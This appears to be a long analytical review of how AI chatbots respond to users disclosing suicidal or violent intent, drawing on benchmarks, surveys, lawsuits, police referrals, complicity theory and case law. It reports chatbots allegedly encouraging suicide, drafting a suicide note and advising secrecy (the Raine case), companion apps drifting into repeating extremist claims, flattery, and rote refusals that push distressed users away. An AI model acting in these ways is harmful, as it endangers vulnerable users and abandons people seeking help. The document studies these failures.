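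Excluding Arya, average risk rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi changed most, and in some conversations it began by rejecting extremist claims and ended by repeating them. Risk did not fall when users moved from curiosity to wanting to act, which is when safeguards should be strongest. Dukić and colleagues found that only Claude consistently de-escalated. It recognised where a conversation was heading, suggested constructive things to do and encouraged the user to talk to someone they trusted.

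The finding that risk rose over time calls for caution because the analysts had instructions to press harder wherever a system showed signs of agreeing, so the weaker systems faced tougher conversations. Some of the companion apps' extra risk may also come from how the researchers set them up, as loyal, edgy friends who would not judge the user. Claude's lead over the next best systems was small. Grok averaged 1.3, and each system took part in only 18 conversations.

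Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are building with practitioners who have helped people leave violent extremism. As the benchmark's experts, the practitioners check whether the simulated users are believable, and their ratings are the standard for judging any automated scores. Windeler and Rice planned to publish results later in 2026. The practitioners' involvement should make the simulated users more realistic, although they know best how people talk to a mentor, and people may talk to a chatbot differently.

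### The wording of a refusal

Refusals that withhold the same thing can leave users with very different impressions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the refusals by whether the model gave no reason, said it was unable to help, cited its rules, or said the request was wrong. The last type was the most common in most of the models. Refusals were usually explicit and often condemned the request. The models softened them mainly by offering a safer alternative, and less often by showing understanding of the person.

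Li and colleagues draw on linguistic research that treats every refusal as a small threat to the other person's self-image. People usually soften refusals by apologising, hedging or explaining. A refusal that cites company rules places responsibility on the company, while one that calls the request unethical places it on the user. Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism could shame or provoke someone in a sensitive situation and so defeat the purpose of refusing. In earlier research they cite, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them.

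This worry is plausible, but the study measured only what models wrote, not how people reacted. Its 200 requests also covered 14 kinds of harm, so most did not involve a user in distress. A moralising answer may not bother someone asking for malware, but "that would be deeply wrong" could be hard to read for someone who has just admitted, with some shame, that they think about hurting their brother.

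Dukić and colleagues gave their best scores to replies that clearly rejected the user's premises, and *Killer Apps* treated discouragement as a merit in itself. Li and colleagues would be careful about taking such a clear moral stance. An assistant can reconcile the two approaches by objecting to the act without condemning the person, for example by saying, "I won't help with this, and I don't want anyone to get hurt. What happened today?"

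A reply can also offend by pathologising, or treating what someone has said as a symptom, such as by telling a man who is furious with his landlord that he has a disorder. Evidence on this is thin, but clinicians in the VERA-MH study marked the chatbot down for diagnosing the user with a specific condition in 10% of ratings. The automated judge, which used GPT-4o, marked it down for this in only one of the 90 conversations. If automated judges generally overlook this fault, studies that rely on them will make chatbots look more tactful than they are.

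No one seems to have tested whether moralising or pathologising replies make people who disclose harmful intent less likely to disclose it again. Researchers could compare a critical refusal with a neutral one by adapting the proposed experiment with volunteers who describe a quarrel.

### What a simulated user can't show

In most of these tests, the user keeps talking whatever the chatbot says. Judd and colleagues' fictional clients made their next disclosure even if the model had just dismissed them, when a real person might have closed the app. A script that always continues can't test the main argument against refusing, which is that refusal drives people away. It also can't show what someone does after a warm reply.

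The simulated users are also not very lifelike. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. This matters because chatbots have the most trouble with vague disclosures, which seem to be hard to simulate. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by drawing on anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. Goel and colleagues used real posts, but people had written these for others on a forum or social network, and might have put things differently to a chatbot.

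Researchers choose which messages to send, so the failure rates they report don't show how often real users receive a bad reply. Only the companies' logs could show that. A model that fails 5% of tests could harm many people if the failures involve common messages, or almost none if they involve rare ones.

The scores also depend on someone's view of what a good reply contains, and it is still an assumption that a higher-scoring chatbot leaves its users safer. A company running a randomised trial of two acceptable replies could score both on these benchmarks beforehand, then check whether users who received the higher-scoring reply had fewer suicidal thoughts or more contact with other people. If they didn't, the benchmark would need to change.

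## Records from real use: company figures, users' accounts and cases that ended in harm

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

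### How good the estimate is

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, checked them with outside clinicians and used a detection system to estimate how common the conversations are. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. A system that catches a useful share of the real cases will also produce some false alarms, and because real cases are so rare, even a few false alarms affect the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users, those errors would account for a third of the 0.15%.

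The 0.15% could also be too low, because the system will miss some people and the figure leaves out users who only hint at suicide. (OpenAI's other figure, that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, does include hints.) Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because many of the same people probably come back.

The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually suicidal. Ajmani and colleagues note that 12.8 million American adults, or about one in 20, seriously considered suicide in 2023. That figure covers a whole year and includes people who had no plan, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate.

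OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before the update. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a poor reply each week, about 42,000 still would after the update. If the starting rate had been 1%, about 4,200 would.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15% figure since then. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still cited it in November 2026.

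Often only the user and the company know about these conversations. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a national survey of adolescents and young adults, 19.2% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told no one. Most of them were probably not in crisis, but a parent or doctor would not have known to ask how the chatbot replied.

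### Why people in crisis choose a chatbot

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. They defined a crisis broadly, and only four respondents described active suicidal ideation at the time. Many had just quarrelled with the person they would normally confide in. About a third said they had no access to a professional or friend at that moment. A third feared being judged, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Nearly half used the chatbot mainly to vent.

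Varadarajan and colleagues reached more people at high risk. They surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. The most common reason for choosing AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Only 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 71.3% were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, so a company can't assume that these users only need to be directed to a therapist.

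One in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, and had nobody to watch him if either of them was hospitalized. An assistant that automatically alerted a third party would give someone like her the same reason to keep quiet.

Most people in both surveys were pleased with the help they got. In the smaller one, 79% were satisfied, and 60% said they then did something constructive, such as trying a coping exercise, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to the next morning, when they could call their therapist. Neither survey had a comparison group, though, so some of these people might have taken the same steps without a chatbot.

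In the larger survey, participants with past-year suicidal ideation reported similar benefits to those without it, but more reliance on AI and more harmful experiences. Overall, 54% of participants said a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, the figure was 90.5%.

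That 54% covers very different kinds of behaviour, and participants judged for themselves what counted. People in worse distress may also start conversations that are harder for a model to handle. Exposure to these replies was not related to how often someone used AI, so advising people to use chatbots less might not protect them much.

### How users experience refusals and hotline messages

The best-known accounts of refusal come from *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), which draws on 19 interviews from early 2024. Most interviewees valued a patient listener that was always available, and a majority said safety messages had disrupted this. An 18-year-old said that when the AI rejects you after you show strong emotion, it seems like "you lost your last chance to talk to people". Another began avoiding whatever had caused the chatbot to flag a message.

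A 24-year-old told a chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional and that it was no substitute for a person. This advice would have been reasonable the first time, but repeating it ignored what she had just said and amounted to withdrawing from the conversation.

Siddals and colleagues report that these rejections were the closest their participants came to describing harm. A later paper, *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), argues that an abrupt refusal can cause psychological harm and may thereby raise the risk of physical harm. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper illustrates it with phrases from the same interviews, so it adds little independent evidence. The interviews show that refusals can hurt people and teach them to censor themselves, but they can't show how often this happens or whether anyone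 came to physical harm as a result.

None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. Helpline numbers could still be useful, because zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, or higher if only some of the respondents had received a number. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate called a helpline, that would be 12,000 people each week.

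In the larger survey, 89.1% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but those who saw this more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or some harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone the person trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Some of this association may arise because people with supportive friends mentioned them to the chatbot, which then suggested contacting them. Making the suggestion still takes little effort, and it addresses the fear of being a burden more directly than giving a phone number does.

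Varadarajan and colleagues then asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers used these rankings to score how strongly each person preferred being given resources or handed over to a human, rather than receiving replies that kept the conversation going. Scores could range from −3 to +3, with positive numbers favouring resources or a handover. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. Developers who ask the general public how a chatbot should handle a crisis will therefore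 hear more support for handovers than they would from the people most affected. These preferences don't prove which response helps most, because a person who wants to die may dislike the response that would keep them alive, but a handover won't protect people who avoid it.

Participants also valued honesty about uncertainty and limitations more than warmth, which came last of seven qualities. Flattery and generic replies both correlated with worse outcomes (0.39 and 0.37, respectively), so a stock message of concern can fail to help a user even when it contains nothing dangerous.

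### People the surveys miss

Siddals and colleagues interviewed only people who had had at least three conversations about mental health with a chatbot, each at least 20 minutes long. This excluded anyone who gave up after a chatbot refused their first disclosure, so the study would tend to understate how many people refusals drive away. It could also understate the harm from engaging, because people with good experiences had more reason to volunteer. Most interviewees were well educated and had milder problems, and most used Pi, a chatbot built for friendly conversation.

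Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so they reached people already looking for support. They asked each person to recall one memorable occasion and did not collect transcripts. Varadarajan and colleagues recruited from a panel of people who take paid surveys. Both studies included only adults in the United States, and neither could include anyone who had died.

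None of the three studies set out to find people who had told a chatbot they wanted to hurt someone else. Such people have reason not to answer a survey, particularly now that companies report some users to the police. Most public information about them comes from criminal cases.

### Raine: crisis referrals alongside alleged encouragement

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to rely on it heavily, and that it encouraged his self-destructive thoughts, drafted a suicide letter and gave him details about his method in his last hours. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plans where his family might see it. OpenAI has responded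 in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be true. If they are, a hundred referrals did not make up for the rest of what the assistant said, and counting referrals would have made a dangerous conversation look safe. The family says the assistant harmed him by giving him operational help and encouraging him to hide his plans. An assistant can ask a boy how he is feeling and who could be with him tonight without giving such help or encouraging secrecy.

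The case is therefore a strong argument for withholding operational help and a weaker one for refusing to talk. It still gives some support for refusing, because OpenAI acknowledged after the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, and ending a conversation early prevents it from deteriorating later. Until a company can show that its model stays safe after hundreds of messages, it has good reason to bring in a human or check the conversation independently, even if it doesn't end the chat.

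### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a report

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations described violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI later found the shooter had opened a second account.

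The ban did not prevent the attack, and the second account shows that a ban may not even keep someone off the service. Nobody can tell from this case whether the ban made the attack more likely. There is also no evidence that a longer or kinder conversation would have changed the shooter's mind.

The case for reporting is stronger, because a report would at least have given someone outside the company a chance to act. But local police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which were later returned to their owner. A report eight months before the attack might have prompted them to look again, or it might have added little to what they already knew.

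OpenAI has since widened its criteria for reporting users to law enforcement. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a policy from April 2026 under which the company can report a user even if they have not specified a target, a means and a time. This should lead to reports on more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but also on more people who would never have attacked anyone.

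### Florida: a report before any attack

박 reports that a Florida man told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described her hobbies and the places she often went. OpenAI's systems detected the danger. The company reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. Police arrested the man before he had attacked anyone.

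After he pleaded guilty, a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. He had also lost his job as a financial analyst. His lawyer said he owned no guns. Even if that was true, he was tracking his former girlfriend's movements and writing about killing her. She was entitled to protection from him, and a conversation with a chatbot could not have provided it.

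The messages gave reviewers a target and a deadline, far more than most angry remarks contain. They also accumulated over several conversations. If ChatGPT had shut him out after the first threat, OpenAI might have had too little evidence to justify a report. This supports letting a conversation continue while a human reviews it, provided the model gives no help with the plan, but it does little to justify encouraging a user to incriminate himself.

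Rijo cites a report that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's right, the investigators could not tell whether ChatGPT had challenged him, encouraged him or led him into the subject. Courts need both sides of the conversation, as do researchers studying how an assistant should respond.

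### Why these cases can't give rates

Each of these cases became public because someone died or the police made an arrest. The public doesn't hear about users who felt better after talking to ChatGPT about suicide, or who got a bare refusal and called a friend, so these cases can't show what share of conversations end badly.

Some users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. Many of them would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt. Finding a dozen or even a hundred such cases therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the total.

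Success stories have the same problem, because police can't observe the attack that an arrest may have prevented. Individual cases are more useful for showing how something can fail, such as a ban that a user evades or a transcript that is missing half the conversation. A company can fix such faults without knowing how common they are.

### Police referrals and the people who review chats

OpenAI says the more than 200 reports it made to the authorities between July and September 2026 were helping to disrupt violent plots. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly one report for every four million people. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A rise could mean more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold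 for reporting. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of those figures.

The referrals are separate from government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data between January and June 2026. The authorities who made those requests often already had some reason for concern, whereas a referral may be the first they hear of a person.

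OpenAI's automated systems send conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, whom the company described in August 2025 as a small team. They can ban the user or, if the threat seems imminent, refer the case to the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that must search millions of messages and cannot keep up. Even a correct decision can come too late to prevent harm. The Florida man had given himself until the end of the month, so with a backlog of a few weeks, a reviewer could have read his threats after the deadline.

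*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found that alerts about suicidal teenagers had not reached their parents. In cases involving violence, Constantin writes that since July 2026 parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their child's account. This alert matters all the more because the company has already cut off the teenager's account by then.

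### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

A bigger review team would help, but even an excellent detection system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose an assistant has one million users, ten of whom will attack someone. The system detects 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. (These rates are invented for the example.)

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
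- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

About one flagged user in 112 is an attacker, even though the system correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users. It also misses one of the ten attackers. Catching the tenth would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove about 900 false ones.

The same system would do much better with suicidal planning, because such planning is far more common. If 0.15% of the million users had disclosed suicidal plans, the system would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other users, so more than half of its alerts would be right. But it would only be detecting what people had written, which is much easier than predicting what they will do.

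Human reviewers can make the reports that reach the police more accurate. If they dismissed 99% of the false alerts about violence and kept eight of the nine true ones, the police would receive about 18 reports, eight of them about real attackers. The reviewers would have to read more than 1,000 conversations to do this. With 800 million users a week, the same false-alarm rate would produce 800,000 false alerts. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 1,900 people working 35 hours a week.

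The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the company does with an alert. If the assistant asks what has happened and declines to help with any plan, the thousand harmless users lose very little, and some may be glad that it asked. If the company bans all 1,009, a thousand harmless people lose their accounts. If it reports them all, the police question a thousand people who were never going to attack anyone, and may take longer to reach the nine who were. An assistant can therefore engage on fairly weak evidence, but a company needs much stronger evidence before it calls the police.

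## Where engagement becomes complicity

While human reviewers decide whether to call the police, the assistant may still be talking to the user. Some of what it says could make an attack or a suicide more likely, and a person who knowingly gave the same help would share the blame. Philosophers call this complicity, but they disagree about what makes someone complicit.

### What makes a helper complicit

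Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be responsible for the deaths. Kutz thinks the airmen were responsible, because each meant to do his part in the raid.

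Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin put less weight on intention. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know that they are contributing. They need not want the wrong to happen, and ignorance doesn't excuse them if they ought to have known. How much blame they deserve depends on four things:

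blame = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility for contributing, size of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is mainly useful as a checklist. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, lists several things that affect the size of a contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong, whether the helper could reverse it, and whether the helper had a part in the planning.

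Suppose a taxi driver takes a man to a house, knowing that the man means to kill someone there. The driver only wants the fare, and the man would otherwise have walked. The driver is complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account. He contributes less because the man would have walked anyway, and he doesn't share the man's purpose, but he still bears some blame. Kutz's account fits this case less easily, because the driver doesn't intend to take part in a killing.

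### A helper without intentions

An assistant's words can affect what a user does, so it can contribute causally to harm. It can also use an earlier disclosure to interpret a later request, which works like knowledge even if philosophers would hesitate to call it that. Shared purpose is harder to attribute to an assistant. If it has no aims of its own, it can't intend to do its part in anything, and on Kutz's account it could hardly be complicit.

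The company behind the assistant is harder to excuse, because its staff chose how to train the model and can change or stop it. However, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which reviewers read a conversation after an automated system flags it, usually long after ChatGPT has replied. Until a reviewer reads the conversation, the company knows only that some of its users will express harmful intent. That knowledge still meets Lepora and Goodin's test if the company should have prepared for such users, just as a carmaker should prepare for crashes without knowing who will have one.

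Once a reviewer has read the messages, the company knows about the user and can close the account, look for the user's other accounts and call the police. Its position is then much closer to a human helper's, and doing nothing becomes someone's choice. It therefore seems clearest to say that whether the assistant contributed depends on its replies, while the blame falls on the people who build and run it.

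### What courts have counted as help

American courts have had to decide when words alone amount to help. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged two strangers, one in England and one in Canada, to kill themselves. Both died. State law punished anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists" a suicide. In *State of Minnesota v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide as violations of free speech but upheld the ban on assisting it.

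The judges took "assist" to mean providing a person with what they need to commit suicide. They held that speech can do this if it is directed at a particular person, such as instructions on methods, but that expressing a moral view or offering general comfort is not assistance. A dissenting judge thought assistance required some concrete act beyond speech, and worried that the majority's reading could make it a crime to publish a book. The majority answered that the law covers only speech aimed at a specific person.

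The court sent the case back because the trial judge had found only that Melchert-Dinkel advised and encouraged. The trial judge then convicted him of assisting the English man, whom he had told about a method, and of attempting to assist the Canadian woman, who had ignored his advice about how to die. An appeal court later upheld only the first conviction. Another Minnesota court used the same distinction in the trial of Final Exit, a right-to-die group. According to Midpage, the judge told the jury that moral views and general comfort are not assistance, and the jury convicted the group.

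This distinction limits what a state may punish, but it doesn't show that encouragement is harmless. Melchert-Dinkel won his victims' trust with false sympathy and a false promise to die too, and this may have done as much damage as his instructions.

Encouragement can also become pressure. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself. She had first urged him to get professional help, but he refused. Later she helped him plan his death, scolded him for delaying, told him his family would accept it and made him promise to go through with it.

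The trial judge found that these messages were reckless but had not caused Roy's death, because until the last night his actions were his own. Partway through the attempt, Roy became frightened and got himself to safety. Carter, who was on the phone, told him to go back, and he did. The judge held that this instruction and her failure to call anyone for help afterward caused his death.

Legal causation therefore began when Roy was hesitating. This fits what is known about suicidal people, many of whom are ambivalent to the end, and it suggests that the most dangerous thing a helper can do is argue someone out of their doubts about dying. The judgment doesn't contradict the Minnesota one, because the Minnesota law covered every kind of encouragement, including a sincere opinion, whereas the Massachusetts judges were dealing with pressure that overcame a vulnerable person's will to live. A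 chatbot that agrees with a user night after night that their situation is hopeless would fall somewhere between these cases.

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting the group use their services. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Under the anti-terrorism law, a company is liable only if it gave "knowing and substantial assistance" to the attack itself. Weaker evidence of knowledge requires stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa.

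To judge whether assistance is substantial, courts consider the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, their relationship to the wrongdoer, their state of mind and how long the help lasted. Almost none of these factors counted against the social media companies. The family did not allege that the attacker had planned the attack on the platforms, or that the companies had given the Islamic State special treatment or "words of encouragement". At most, the companies had failed to do enough to remove the group.

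A conversation with a chatbot could include what that case lacked. The user may work out the plan in the chat, where the chatbot writes each reply for that user alone and may encourage them. The law firm Frost Brown Todd points out that the Court left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way. An AI company would still have a good defense on state of mind, because nobody there wanted the attack to succeed.

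The fourth case concerned a listener's duty to someone outside the conversation. According to Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital in 1969 that he intended to kill her. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

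People generally have no legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or warn others about it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates an exception. A therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone, or who should have concluded this by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

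Psychiatrists had argued that they could not predict violence reliably and tended to see it where there was none. The judges replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. A therapist with a few dozen patients can accept that risk more easily than a company whose systems could flag hundreds of thousands of harmless people.

It isn't clear that the duty would extend to AI companies. Users confide in an assistant much as patients do in a therapist, but the company hasn't accepted them as patients, and it has no established professional standards for deciding when to worry. The parents' claim against the campus police failed because the police had no special relationship with Poddar, even though they had held him in custody. A company might argue that it, like the police, has no special relationship with the user.

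### The suits against AI companies

Most of the families suing OpenAI avoid these questions by arguing that ChatGPT is a defective product. In February 2026 a judge grouped several of these cases, including the one Adam Raine's parents filed, as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the group. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

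The *First Amended Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, with the main ones brought under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, Adam Raine's parents must show that the product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, but not that anyone was careless. Under negligence, they must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The other claims concern unfair business practices, the family's own loss, and the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

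None of these theories requires the parents to prove that ChatGPT had intentions or that anyone at OpenAI knew about their son. The parents do have to prove causation, which OpenAI disputes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cites Adam's statement to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. That makes it harder to show what the chatbot added, but it doesn't settle the matter. The Massachusetts judges held Carter responsible for Conrad Roy's death even though he had attempted suicide several times before that night.

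Some early rulings have favoured plaintiffs without deciding who was at fault:

- In a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy, a federal judge refused in May 2025 to dismiss his mother's claims against Character.AI and Google, as Harrison Dupré, in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, reports. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury will decide the case.
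- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates sued. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case merely because a similar one was under way in a state court, according to Courthouse News.
- A woman who said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off it. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that she succeeded, and that OpenAI also had to give her lawyers his chat logs.

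The Tumbler Ridge cases come closest to *Tarasoff*, because OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's messages. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. British Columbia also sued in September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists the legal theories as negligence and unsafe product design.

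If the allegation is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But Tarasoff's parents alleged that the therapists had concluded Poddar would kill, whereas OpenAI says it decided the shooter's messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. A court would have to decide whether that judgement was reasonable given what staff knew at the time.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion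 chatbots.

Litigation could lead companies to make their assistants withdraw from users more often. A lawyer can quote little from a transcript in which the assistant refused and stopped responding, even if the user died an hour later. To avoid this, courts would have to treat abandoning a suicidal user as a possible product defect too.

### One conversation, four requests

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to kill the business partner who ruined him, and that he doesn't expect to survive it himself. He then makes four requests.

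He starts by asking the assistant to listen, and describes the fraud, the debts and the friends who took his partner's side. Listening doesn't contribute to a killing, and asking what has happened tonight may slow him down, though going over the betrayal repeatedly could keep him angry. What he has disclosed also gives the assistant the information it needs to recognise what his later requests are for.

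Next he asks it to agree that his partner deserves to die. By agreeing, the assistant would start to contribute, because the man presumably has some doubt that the killing would be justified, or he wouldn't be asking, and agreement would weaken that doubt. Carter did something similar when she answered Roy's worries about his family. The assistant can agree that his partner cheated him, if that seems to be true, and that he has good reason to be furious, but it should say plainly that this doesn't justify killing anyone.

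An assistant's agreement with a man who talks of violence may matter more than a drunk friend's would. He can ask for it at any hour and ask again if the answer is lukewarm, and he may take the reply for a neutral opinion. In most of the United States, a person who merely agreed with him would have committed no crime, because the law punishes incitement to violence only when the violence is imminent and likely. The assistant can therefore contribute morally to violence well before anyone would be legally liable.

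Then he asks for a farewell letter to his daughter. Writing it would help him finish his preparations, even though the letter would contain no dangerous information. It would also treat his death as settled and might relieve the guilt about leaving her that could be keeping him alive. Transluce found leading models too willing to write such notes. The assistant can decline to write the letter and ask what he wants her to know. His answer may give him a reason to speak to her, or to someone else, that night.

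He might also ask how to keep his daughter from noticing anything. Advice on hiding a plan contributes to the harm because it makes people who could stop him less likely to step in. An assistant does this if it helps him seem cheerful at dinner or encourages him to keep the conversation secret. Confidentiality is different, because not telling his family leaves them as likely to step in as they were before. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave advice of this kind, and if the allegation is true, it would count against OpenAI even if ChatGPT had never mentioned a method.

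Finally he asks for practical information, perhaps what time his partner's office closes. The assistant could tell anyone else, but it has every reason to recognise that this man's question is part of a plan. By answering, it would be giving him something he needs, in the Minnesota court's terms. The help would also be hard to reverse, because he would still know the answer if the assistant later changed course.

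If he had asked about opening hours before he said anything about killing, the answer would have contributed to his plan, but neither the assistant nor the company would be to blame. Once he disclosed his intent, though, the earlier answer would strengthen the case for a prompt human review, because the company would now know that its product had supplied part of a murder plan.

### Objections

The assistant contributes less if the man could have looked up the opening hours himself, and it may contribute almost nothing if he could have found them in seconds. That alone doesn't make answering acceptable, just as the taxi driver isn't excused because his passenger could have walked. Studies of restricting access to lethal means also suggest that small obstacles deter some people. And even if the man could easily find the information elsewhere, it would be much harder for him to find agreement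 from a patient and apparently impartial listener at three in the morning.

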